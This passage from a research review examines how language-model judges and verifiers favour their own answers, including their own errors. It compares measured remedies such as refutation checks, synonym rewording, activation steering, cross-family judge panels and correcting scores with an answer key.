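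The evidence for this explanation is limited. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the comparison covers only four families that differ in many other ways. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving the same wrong answers to a reasoning model and to the model it was trained from. If both accept them equally often, the errors are probably hard to detect. If the reasoning model accepts more of them, the training has probably changed how it judges answers.

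Verification also helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on knowledge questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it. Self-verification, however, produced little gain on any kind of task.

### Wrong answers about medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controlled more directly for the source of the errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images from five datasets, such as which organ an image shows or where a finding is. Each model then judged its own answers in a new conversation, with the image but without the answer key.

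The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers on average. Balanced accuracy was only about 55 per cent, which implies that they accepted about 81 per cent of their right answers. Acceptance was therefore a weak indicator that an answer was correct.

In the next step of this audit, which Jin and colleagues call VeriMap, every model judged every model's wrong answers with the author hidden, producing 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. A regression adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how readily verifiers accepted each solver's errors. The odds ratio in the table measures the remaining effect of a verifier judging its own answer, where 1 means no effect.

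| Verifier | Own errors accepted (%) | Odds ratio for own errors | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8 | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46.4 | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.5 | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 91.9 | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 86.9 | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77.4 | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 |

If a verifier accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 78 per cent of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means it accepts 93 per cent. General leniency can't explain these ratios, because the regression adjusts for it. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted the most errors but did not have the highest ratio.

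The ratios may still reflect repeated mistakes rather than a preference for the model's own text. A model judging its own error has already answered the question wrong, but when it judges another model's error, it may have answered correctly and can then reject the error regardless of who wrote it. The regression includes terms for each question and for each verifier on each question, which should remove some of this difference but perhaps not all. Jin and colleagues say the ratios don't identify the mechanism.

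### Right answers as a comparison

Jin and colleagues next asked whether verifiers favour all their own answers or mainly the wrong ones. They had all six models judge the same 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the verifiers accepted their own right answers 10.5 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the difference was 17.6 points.

The researchers conclude that a model's general preference for its own output can't fully explain why it accepts its own errors. The gap between the two differences was 7.1 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.2 to 12.0. But the gap varied a lot between models, from 26 points for Gemma-4-E4B to −7 for Phi-4-Multimodal. When the researchers measured it as an odds ratio for each model, none of the six results was significant after correction for multiple tests.

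Repeated beliefs alone could produce this pattern, including the preference for right answers. A hypothetical verifier could solve each question again, always reach its original answer, and accept only answers that match it. It would then accept all its own answers. Among other models' answers, it might accept 70 per cent of the right ones, because it usually gets those questions right too, but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, because there are many possible wrong answers. It would favour its own right answers by 30 percentage points and its own wrong answers by 70, even though it ignores authorship and style.

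### Solving the question again

To test how often models repeat their errors, the researchers had them answer again without seeing their first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one matched the error or was compatible with it 79.0 per cent of the time. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, the models repeated 75.7 per cent, corrected 8.3 per cent, and gave a different wrong or unclear answer for the remaining 16.0 per cent. Even on questions with only two possible answers, they corrected just 13.9 per cent, so most of these errors were stable rather than random.

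Hiding the answer removes any preference for its text but leaves the model's mistaken belief in place. Solving the problem again was a worse way to verify an answer than asking whether it was right, and it accepted between 83 and 95 per cent of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. *SVSR* likewise found that models that check by solving again tend to confirm the answer, while models that try to refute it give more balanced verdicts.

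Models also accept answers just because someone proposes them. In one test, Phi-4-Multimodal judged two competing answers to the same question in separate prompts. It accepted both in 187 of 255 cases. When the two answers were "yes" and "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. Neither a stable mistaken belief nor a preference for one text over the other explains accepting both answers. The test needs no answer key, so experimenters can easily use it to detect general leniency.

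### A check that can refute the answer

Jin and colleagues used these findings to design MirageCheck, which rechecks each answer the model has accepted. The model first answers the question again without seeing the earlier answer. The procedure then has three steps, each in a new context:

- Contrast: the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them. If one answer places a mass in the left lung and the other in the right, it might ask which side the mass is on.
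- Measure: the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
- Bind: the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. If that isn't the original answer, the system withdraws its acceptance.

Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck accepted 39.5 per cent of wrong answers. The best competing method, which has the model describe relevant visual evidence before it sees the answer, accepted 58.9 per cent. Balanced accuracy was 61.2 per cent with MirageCheck and 57.8 per cent with the other method. On the hardest dataset, MedXpert-QA, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary verification. MirageCheck used about nine model requests per answer.

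Much of the improvement came from a stricter threshold. On PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets, MirageCheck cut the false positive rate from 72.5 to 40.3 per cent and the true positive rate from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent. These averages imply that the verifiers became less lenient (c rose from −0.82 to −0.12) and somewhat better at telling right from wrong (d′ rose from 0.45 to 0.73). As a control, the researchers withdrew the same number of acceptances at random. This lowered balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 55.3 per cent, whereas MirageCheck raised it to 64.2 per cent.

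They also had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the verifier's verdict and explanation. With ordinary self-verification, accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 per cent, and the verifier accepted a wrong answer at least once in 88 per cent of the cases that began with an error. With MirageCheck, the verifier did so in 43 per cent of such cases, and accuracy barely changed, ending at 41.3 per cent. The stricter check stopped bad feedback from making the answers worse, but it didn't help the models find the right ones.

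### Telling leniency, repeated mistakes and preference apart

A verifier can accept its own wrong answer because it is lenient in general, because it still holds the mistaken belief behind the answer, or because it prefers its own text. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs other models' wrong answers to questions that the verifier also got wrong. For each explanation, the table uses invented acceptance rates to show the pattern expected if only that explanation applied.

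| Answer the verifier judges | Leniency only (%) | Repeated mistakes only (%) | Preference only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own wrong answer | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| The same wrong answer, written by another model | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| A different wrong answer to the same question | 70 | 40 | 40 |

An experiment that includes only a model's own answers can't distinguish these three explanations, because they all predict the same rate in the first row. Testing the verifier on other models' errors shows whether it is lenient with everyone. But if some of those errors are on questions the verifier answered correctly, the comparison still can't separate repeated mistakes from self-preference.

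The decisive comparison is between the first two rows. Roytburg and colleagues made it in the pairwise format, using a version of their evaluator quality baseline limited to proxies with the same wrong answer. Three large judges still preferred their own text. Jin and colleagues' data could support a similar test, but many of the answers are too short to have much style. If two models both write "left lung", the verifier has no difference in text on which to base a preference. Longer explanations that reach the same wrong conclusion would be a better test.

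The true positive rate is also useful, because a verifier with a lower threshold for its own text should accept more of its own right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed this pattern on *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of difficult proofs. It accepted 92.9 per cent of the correct steps in its own proofs and 85.1 per cent of those in GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching errors in Gemini's proofs, so part of the pattern comes from the proofs.

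A model can also verify its own work poorly for reasons that have little to do with authorship. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied coding agents built on recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. When the agents reviewed a finished program without knowing who had written it, their verdicts were right 53 per cent of the time. A model that judges code this inaccurately will miss many of its own mistakes even if it treats everyone's code alike.

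### Self-verification as a measure of confidence

A verifier can also estimate the probability that an answer is right, and the system can withhold answers with low scores. AUROC, which Khullar and colleagues used for ratings of code patches, measures how well such scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Self-preference lowers AUROC only if it raises the scores of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

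Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this with five small open models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and the science dataset ARC-Challenge. Each model chose the option with the highest average log probability per token, then gave a probability that this answer was true. Phalod compared that self-check with two measures of confidence that need no second prompt: an option's average log probability per token and its total log probability.

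| Model and dataset | AUROC, average | AUROC, total | AUROC, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The self-check worked very well for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions. If the model had answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its error rate would have been 12 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when average log probability was used to measure confidence. On TruthfulQA, the self-check helped less than total log probability. For the DeepSeek model, it was worse than average log probability on both datasets, and TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The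 total log probability column is only roughly comparable with the others, because that method can choose a different option and Phalod scored it on the options it chose.

These results don't measure self-preference, since no model judged another model's answers. The best result may also overstate how well a model detects its own mistakes, because the option with the highest average log probability may not be the answer the model would give if asked directly. Some of the errors may therefore come from the method of choosing an answer, and a model can easily reject an answer it would not have given.

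### Fair comparisons of generating and judging

The same problem affects the wider claim that models judge answers better than they generate them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that judging usually requires a choice between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while generating an answer requires a whole sequence, any step of which can go wrong. Guessing alone can therefore make a model score higher at judging than at generating. Suppose a model knows 40 per cent of the answers in a set and generates the right answer 40 per cent of the time. If it judges an equal mix of right and wrong answers and guesses whenever it doesn't know, it is right 70 per cent of the time. A fair comparison must correct for guessing or use the same number of options for both tasks.

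The share of right answers also affects measured self-verification. *Hard2Verify* compared the share of steps each model got right in its own proofs with the share it judged correctly, and found that judging was usually more accurate. But a model that accepted every step would judge as many steps correctly as it had got right, so even a slight ability to catch errors would make judging look easier than solving. Such leniency is common on this benchmark. For example, the scores for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of correct steps and 90 per cent of incorrect ones.

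To compare how well models judge their own work and others', an experimenter should have several models write answers and have each model judge every answer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) did this with two models on programming problems. Each model reviewed and revised its own drafts and the other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
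| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude fixed similar numbers of programs when they reviewed the same drafts. If the experimenters had tested only self-review, GPT-5.5 would have looked far better than Claude at finding its own mistakes, even though most of the difference in fixes came from the drafts. GPT-5.5 also broke more of Claude's working programs than Claude did, which a count of fixes alone would not show.

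The checks being compared should also use similar resources. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7 per cent of them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. Both methods used two reviews, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Planted errors also remove the main difficulty of self-verification, because they don't come from the reviewer's own mistaken beliefs.

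Jin and colleagues compared MirageCheck with two other methods that also make about nine requests per answer. Taking the majority of nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76 per cent of wrong answers. Accepting an answer when enough of nine new solutions agreed with it let through 99.6 per cent, while MirageCheck accepted 56 per cent. Only 1,103 of the 2,400 answers received a verdict from all three methods, so the exact figures are uncertain, but extra attempts by the same model clearly did little to expose errors that it kept repeating.

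## Ways to reduce the bias

A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because of familiar wording, a mistaken belief or a hard question, and a remedy for one of these causes may leave the others untouched. A remedy may also make the judge vote for itself less often overall, including when its own answer is better. A fair test therefore has to count both the undeserved self-votes that the remedy corrects and the deserved ones that it reverses.

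### Disguising the judge's answer

If a judge favours its own answer because of the wording, rewording the answer should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this on QuALITY, whose passages average about 4,200 words. Five open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, each answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders and with access to the passage. The researchers kept only comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct and the model gave the same verdict in both orders. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73 per cent of these comparisons, but its answer was correct in 66 per cent.

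A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms and left the rival's answer unchanged. All five judges became more accurate on the questions they had lost. The table shows the results for four further judges, in per cent.

| Judge | Accuracy on lost questions, before | After | Own text identified, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
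| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the rate of harmful self-preference by 3 to 7 points, so most of it remained. Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop to weaker self-recognition, but Mistral Small improved the most even though it hardly ever recognized its own text before the change. The synonyms may instead have made the text less familiar to the judge.

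The edits could also have made the answers worse, but two checks suggest otherwise. Thirty annotators gave 2,500 judgments on 500 answers before and after the edit, and found no difference in quality. Judge models also reacted less to the same edits when they had written neither answer.

The edit can still lower accuracy, because it also makes a judge less likely to vote for its own correct answers. Across all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, but it fell by 2.8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the three judges with the clearest harmful self-preference. DeepSeek-V3's answer was the correct one in about two thirds of its pairs. If the edit makes such a judge vote for its own answer 6 fewer times in every 100 comparisons, regardless of whether that answer is right, it corrects about two verdicts and makes about four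 wrong.

Mahbub and Feng also restyled programs by two Llama judges without changing what the programs did. When Llama 3.3 70B compared its programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, its accuracy on the problems it had lost to that model rose from 22.7 to 54.5 per cent, while its accuracy at identifying its own programs barely changed (13.6 to 14.3 per cent). The percentages imply a sample of only about 22 problems. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy did not improve against three of its six opponents.

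### Why the preference came back

The researchers next tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording. Harmful self-preference increased, though it should have nearly disappeared if wording were the main cause. Judges also claimed their own answers as theirs more often.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, a judge chooses the answer it agrees with, an influence they call "shared belief". The increase in claims of authorship fits this explanation. The judge had worded both texts, so it could tell them apart only by their content, and it claimed as its own the answer it would have given.

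The paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's argument, because the judge disagreed with what it was restating. The published quality checks cover the synonyms, so they don't rule this out.

In a further test, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the judge's own reasoning supported the rival's correct option and the rival's reasoning supported the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, and the weaker ones less often. So an explanation can outweigh a strong judge's belief about which option is correct. This may be because strong judges prefer their own style, or because they write better explanations than their rivals.

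Disguising who wrote an answer cannot correct the judge's mistaken beliefs or make a question easier to judge. This limit matters on QuALITY, where Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference on average after accounting for judging errors.

### Steering the judge's activations

Steering adds a fixed vector to the judge's activations without changing the text. Barzdukas and colleagues tried two vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. One was the average difference in activations between unbiased and biased votes. The other was optimized to make the judge choose the rival's summary in cases of harmful self-preference. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge to give the verdicts of three neutral models.

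The table shows the percentage of votes that each method reversed when the prompt hid who wrote each summary. The last column applies these rates to an invented set of 100 votes, made up of 20 harmful and 40 legitimate votes for the judge's own summary and 40 correct votes for the rival's. Without a remedy, 80 per cent of the judge's votes are correct.

| Method | Harmful votes reversed | Legitimate votes reversed | Correct votes for rival reversed | Accuracy in the example (%) |
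|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, average difference | 97 | 87 | 23 | 55 |
| Steering, optimized | 97 | 47 | 50 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 | 82 |

Both vectors nearly eliminate harmful votes but make the judge much less accurate. Fine-tuning corrects only half as many harmful votes, yet it is the only method that improves the judge in this example. Its training data apparently included the examples used to test it, which would inflate its results.

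The 97 per cent figure also depends on which votes count as harmful. People agreed with 80 per cent of the neutral models' verdicts overall, but with only 44 per cent of those that labelled a vote as harmful. By the human standard, Llama was right in the other 56 per cent of these cases. If steering reversed votes regardless of what people thought, it lowered Llama's agreement with people in these cases from about 56 to 44 per cent.

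Barzdukas and colleagues tested one small judge on one kind of text. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so outside developers can't use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.

A warning in the prompt takes far fewer resources, but it corrected none of the harmful votes. In their study of medical answers, Ansari and colleagues found that naming the authors only slightly reduced how much higher judges ranked their own answers.

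### Measuring the bias without human labels

Choosing a fairer judge requires a cheap way to compare candidates. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) test judges on answers of about equal quality, where a fair judge should not favour its own. Twenty models answered 100 requests from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The scoring cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

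Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times − baseline

The baseline comes from pairs of equally good answers by other models. The researchers pick one answer in each pair as the target and count how often the judge chooses it both times.

| Judge | Own answer chosen both times (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
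|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 27.1 | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 |

Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. The baseline can't remove the effect of general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the judge prefers. If a judge prefers long answers and also writes long ones, the measure counts that as self-preference.

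The same problem makes the negative scores hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a competent judge, choosing the better answer in 84 per cent of pairs with a clear difference in quality. Its negative score may mean that it is too hard on its own work, that it likes fuller answers than it writes, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrated its answers. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, it showed no clear bias on medical replies and favoured its own code, so the direction of its bias may depend on the task. Kimi K2 Thinking also had a negative score, but it chose the better answer in only 51 per cent of the clear pairs, which is no better than guessing, so its score means little.

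### Five comparisons instead of one verdict

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues have the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority of the five choices as the verdict. The idea is that one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, will sway a single overall verdict more easily than five specific ones.

The researchers tried this on four models with high scores, and self-preference fell by an average of 31.5 per cent. Much of that drop came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9 per cent. The other three must have improved by only about 10 to 19 per cent on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. LongCat's remaining bias of about 9 points was still above the study's 8-point limit for an objective judge. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably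 help.

Less consistent judging could produce the same fall. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer both times in 60 per cent of pairs, chooses the rival's both times in 20 per cent, and changes its verdict in the rest. If it is equally consistent on other models' answers, the baseline is 40 per cent and its self-preference is 20 points. If a new prompt makes it change its verdict more often, the shares might drop to 45 and 15 per cent. The baseline would then fall to 30 per cent and self-preference to 15 points, although three quarters of its consistent verdicts would still favour its own answers. Yang and colleagues report that the judges could still identify clearly better answers, but that doesn't show whether they remained consistent on close pairs.

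A better procedure can make a judge more accurate without making it fairer to other models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine procedures on five judges. In the most successful one, the judge scored several criteria and reasoned step by step, then repeated the comparison in the other order. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but brought no significant gain for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't measure self-preference.

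The study also found that when the content was the same, four of the five judges chose the version with headings and lists 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for people. Removing the formatting from all answers before judging would be a simple way to stop it from influencing the verdict, and would treat every model alike.

### Training a model to verify

A model can also learn to check its own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Yuxin Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning. Each model solved mathematics problems, and a program compared its answers with the key. The model then judged whether its own solutions were correct, and earned a reward only for correct judgments. Half of the solutions in each batch were right and half were wrong, so always accepting them would have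 earned a reward only half the time.

The researchers trained a second version of each model on problem-solving alone. They then had all the versions judge solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows each version's accuracy as a judge, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
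| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained to verify also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. The largest model trained to verify averaged 38.4 per cent across six benchmarks and used about a quarter as many tokens as the version trained to solve, which averaged 38.9 per cent. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best result, 40.3 per cent.

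These results show better checking, but they can't show whether the judges favoured their own work less, because the test in the table used another model's solutions. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers might well make a model less lenient towards itself. Testing this would require comparing how often the model accepts its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, before and after training.

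The training also left out every problem that the model had failed on all attempts. This saves computation but removes the cases in which a model's errors are most likely to come from a stable misconception, like those that Jin and colleagues found with medical images. This kind of training may therefore teach a model to catch its occasional slips without correcting its firm misconceptions.

### Judges from other families

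The simplest remedy is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers. This removes self-preference by definition, and choosing a judge from an unrelated model family removes family preference too. In self-verification, a verifier from another family usually helps more than having the solver check its own answer.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the judge can make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the most accurate model from each developer as a judge and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted their wrong answers when they matched its own.

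Averaging scores from a panel of judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bias. If one of five judges overrates its own answers by 10 points, the panel's average overrates them by 2. Excluding that judge only when the panel scores its answers would remove those 2 points, but it can create a new error if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose three judges would give equally good answers a 6, a 7 and an 8, for an average of 7. If the strictest judge is excluded only for its own answers, those answers get 7.5. A developer can avoid this by excluding the judge for every model, or by first correcting for differences in strictness.

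Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges on IFEval, using the largest judge from each of five model families. The panel showed less self-preference than its members did individually and was at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Including good judges mattered more than including many families.

A panel's membership can also change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel, with one judge from each of four families, with panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5 per cent of comparisons. Balance doesn't fully cancel family preference, because some families' judges show more of it than others. Gemma's judges favour their own family more than Llama's do, which still gives Gemma an advantage of about 1.2 points over Llama after averaging over four judges. For comparison, the median gap between neighbouring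 models in a recent top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.1 points.

Panels may contain so few independent votes because their judges share training data and methods. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's value fell from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93. Each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member.

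| Test | Panel of nine (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, relations between sentences | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SNLI, relations between sentences | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaNLI, choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench, choosing the better answer | 92.7 | 95.5 |

Kohli identified the best judge using the correct labels, which developers often don't have. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly helped. A panel therefore protects reasonably well against one model's self-preference, but poorly against errors or biases that all the models share.

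### Correcting scores with an answer key

Another option is to keep the biased judge and correct its scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, using questions with known answers. With the true and false positive rates from the discussion of self-verification, the correction is

estimated accuracy = (share of answers accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

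Suppose a judge accepts 74 per cent of its own answers. On a labelled sample, it accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The estimated accuracy of its answers is then (0.74 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 60 per cent. If the developer had instead measured how often the judge accepts other models' wrong answers, and found 30 per cent, the estimate would be 73 per cent, which would still include the judge's bias towards its own answers.

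This correction works whatever the cause of the bias, but it needs labelled questions similar to those the judge will grade. It also corrects only the average score, so it can't show which accepted answers are wrong.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Measured effect | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the judge's answer | Recognized or familiar wording | Harmful rate down 3 to 7 points for four judges | Lowers some strong judges' accuracy; leaves mistaken beliefs |
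| Rival's answer in the judge's wording | Differences in style | Harmful self-preference rose | The judge follows its beliefs about content |
| Steering | Activations linked to votes for itself | 97% of harmful votes reversed with authors hidden | Also reversed 47 to 87% of legitimate votes |
| Five separate comparisons | One feature swaying the whole verdict | Average fall of 31.5% for four judges | Most of the gain came from one judge; less consistent verdicts could explain it |
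| Training to verify | Weak checking | 5 to 17 points more accurate on another model's solutions | No test of favouritism; leaves out the hardest problems |
| Judge from another family | Authorship and family ties | Removes self-preference by definition | Shared mistakes and tastes remain |
| Mixed panel | One judge's bias | Less self-preference on IFEval | Nine judges were worth about two independent votes |
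| Correction with an answer key | Any stable bias in average scores | Not tested on self-preference | Needs labelled questions; can't correct single verdicts |
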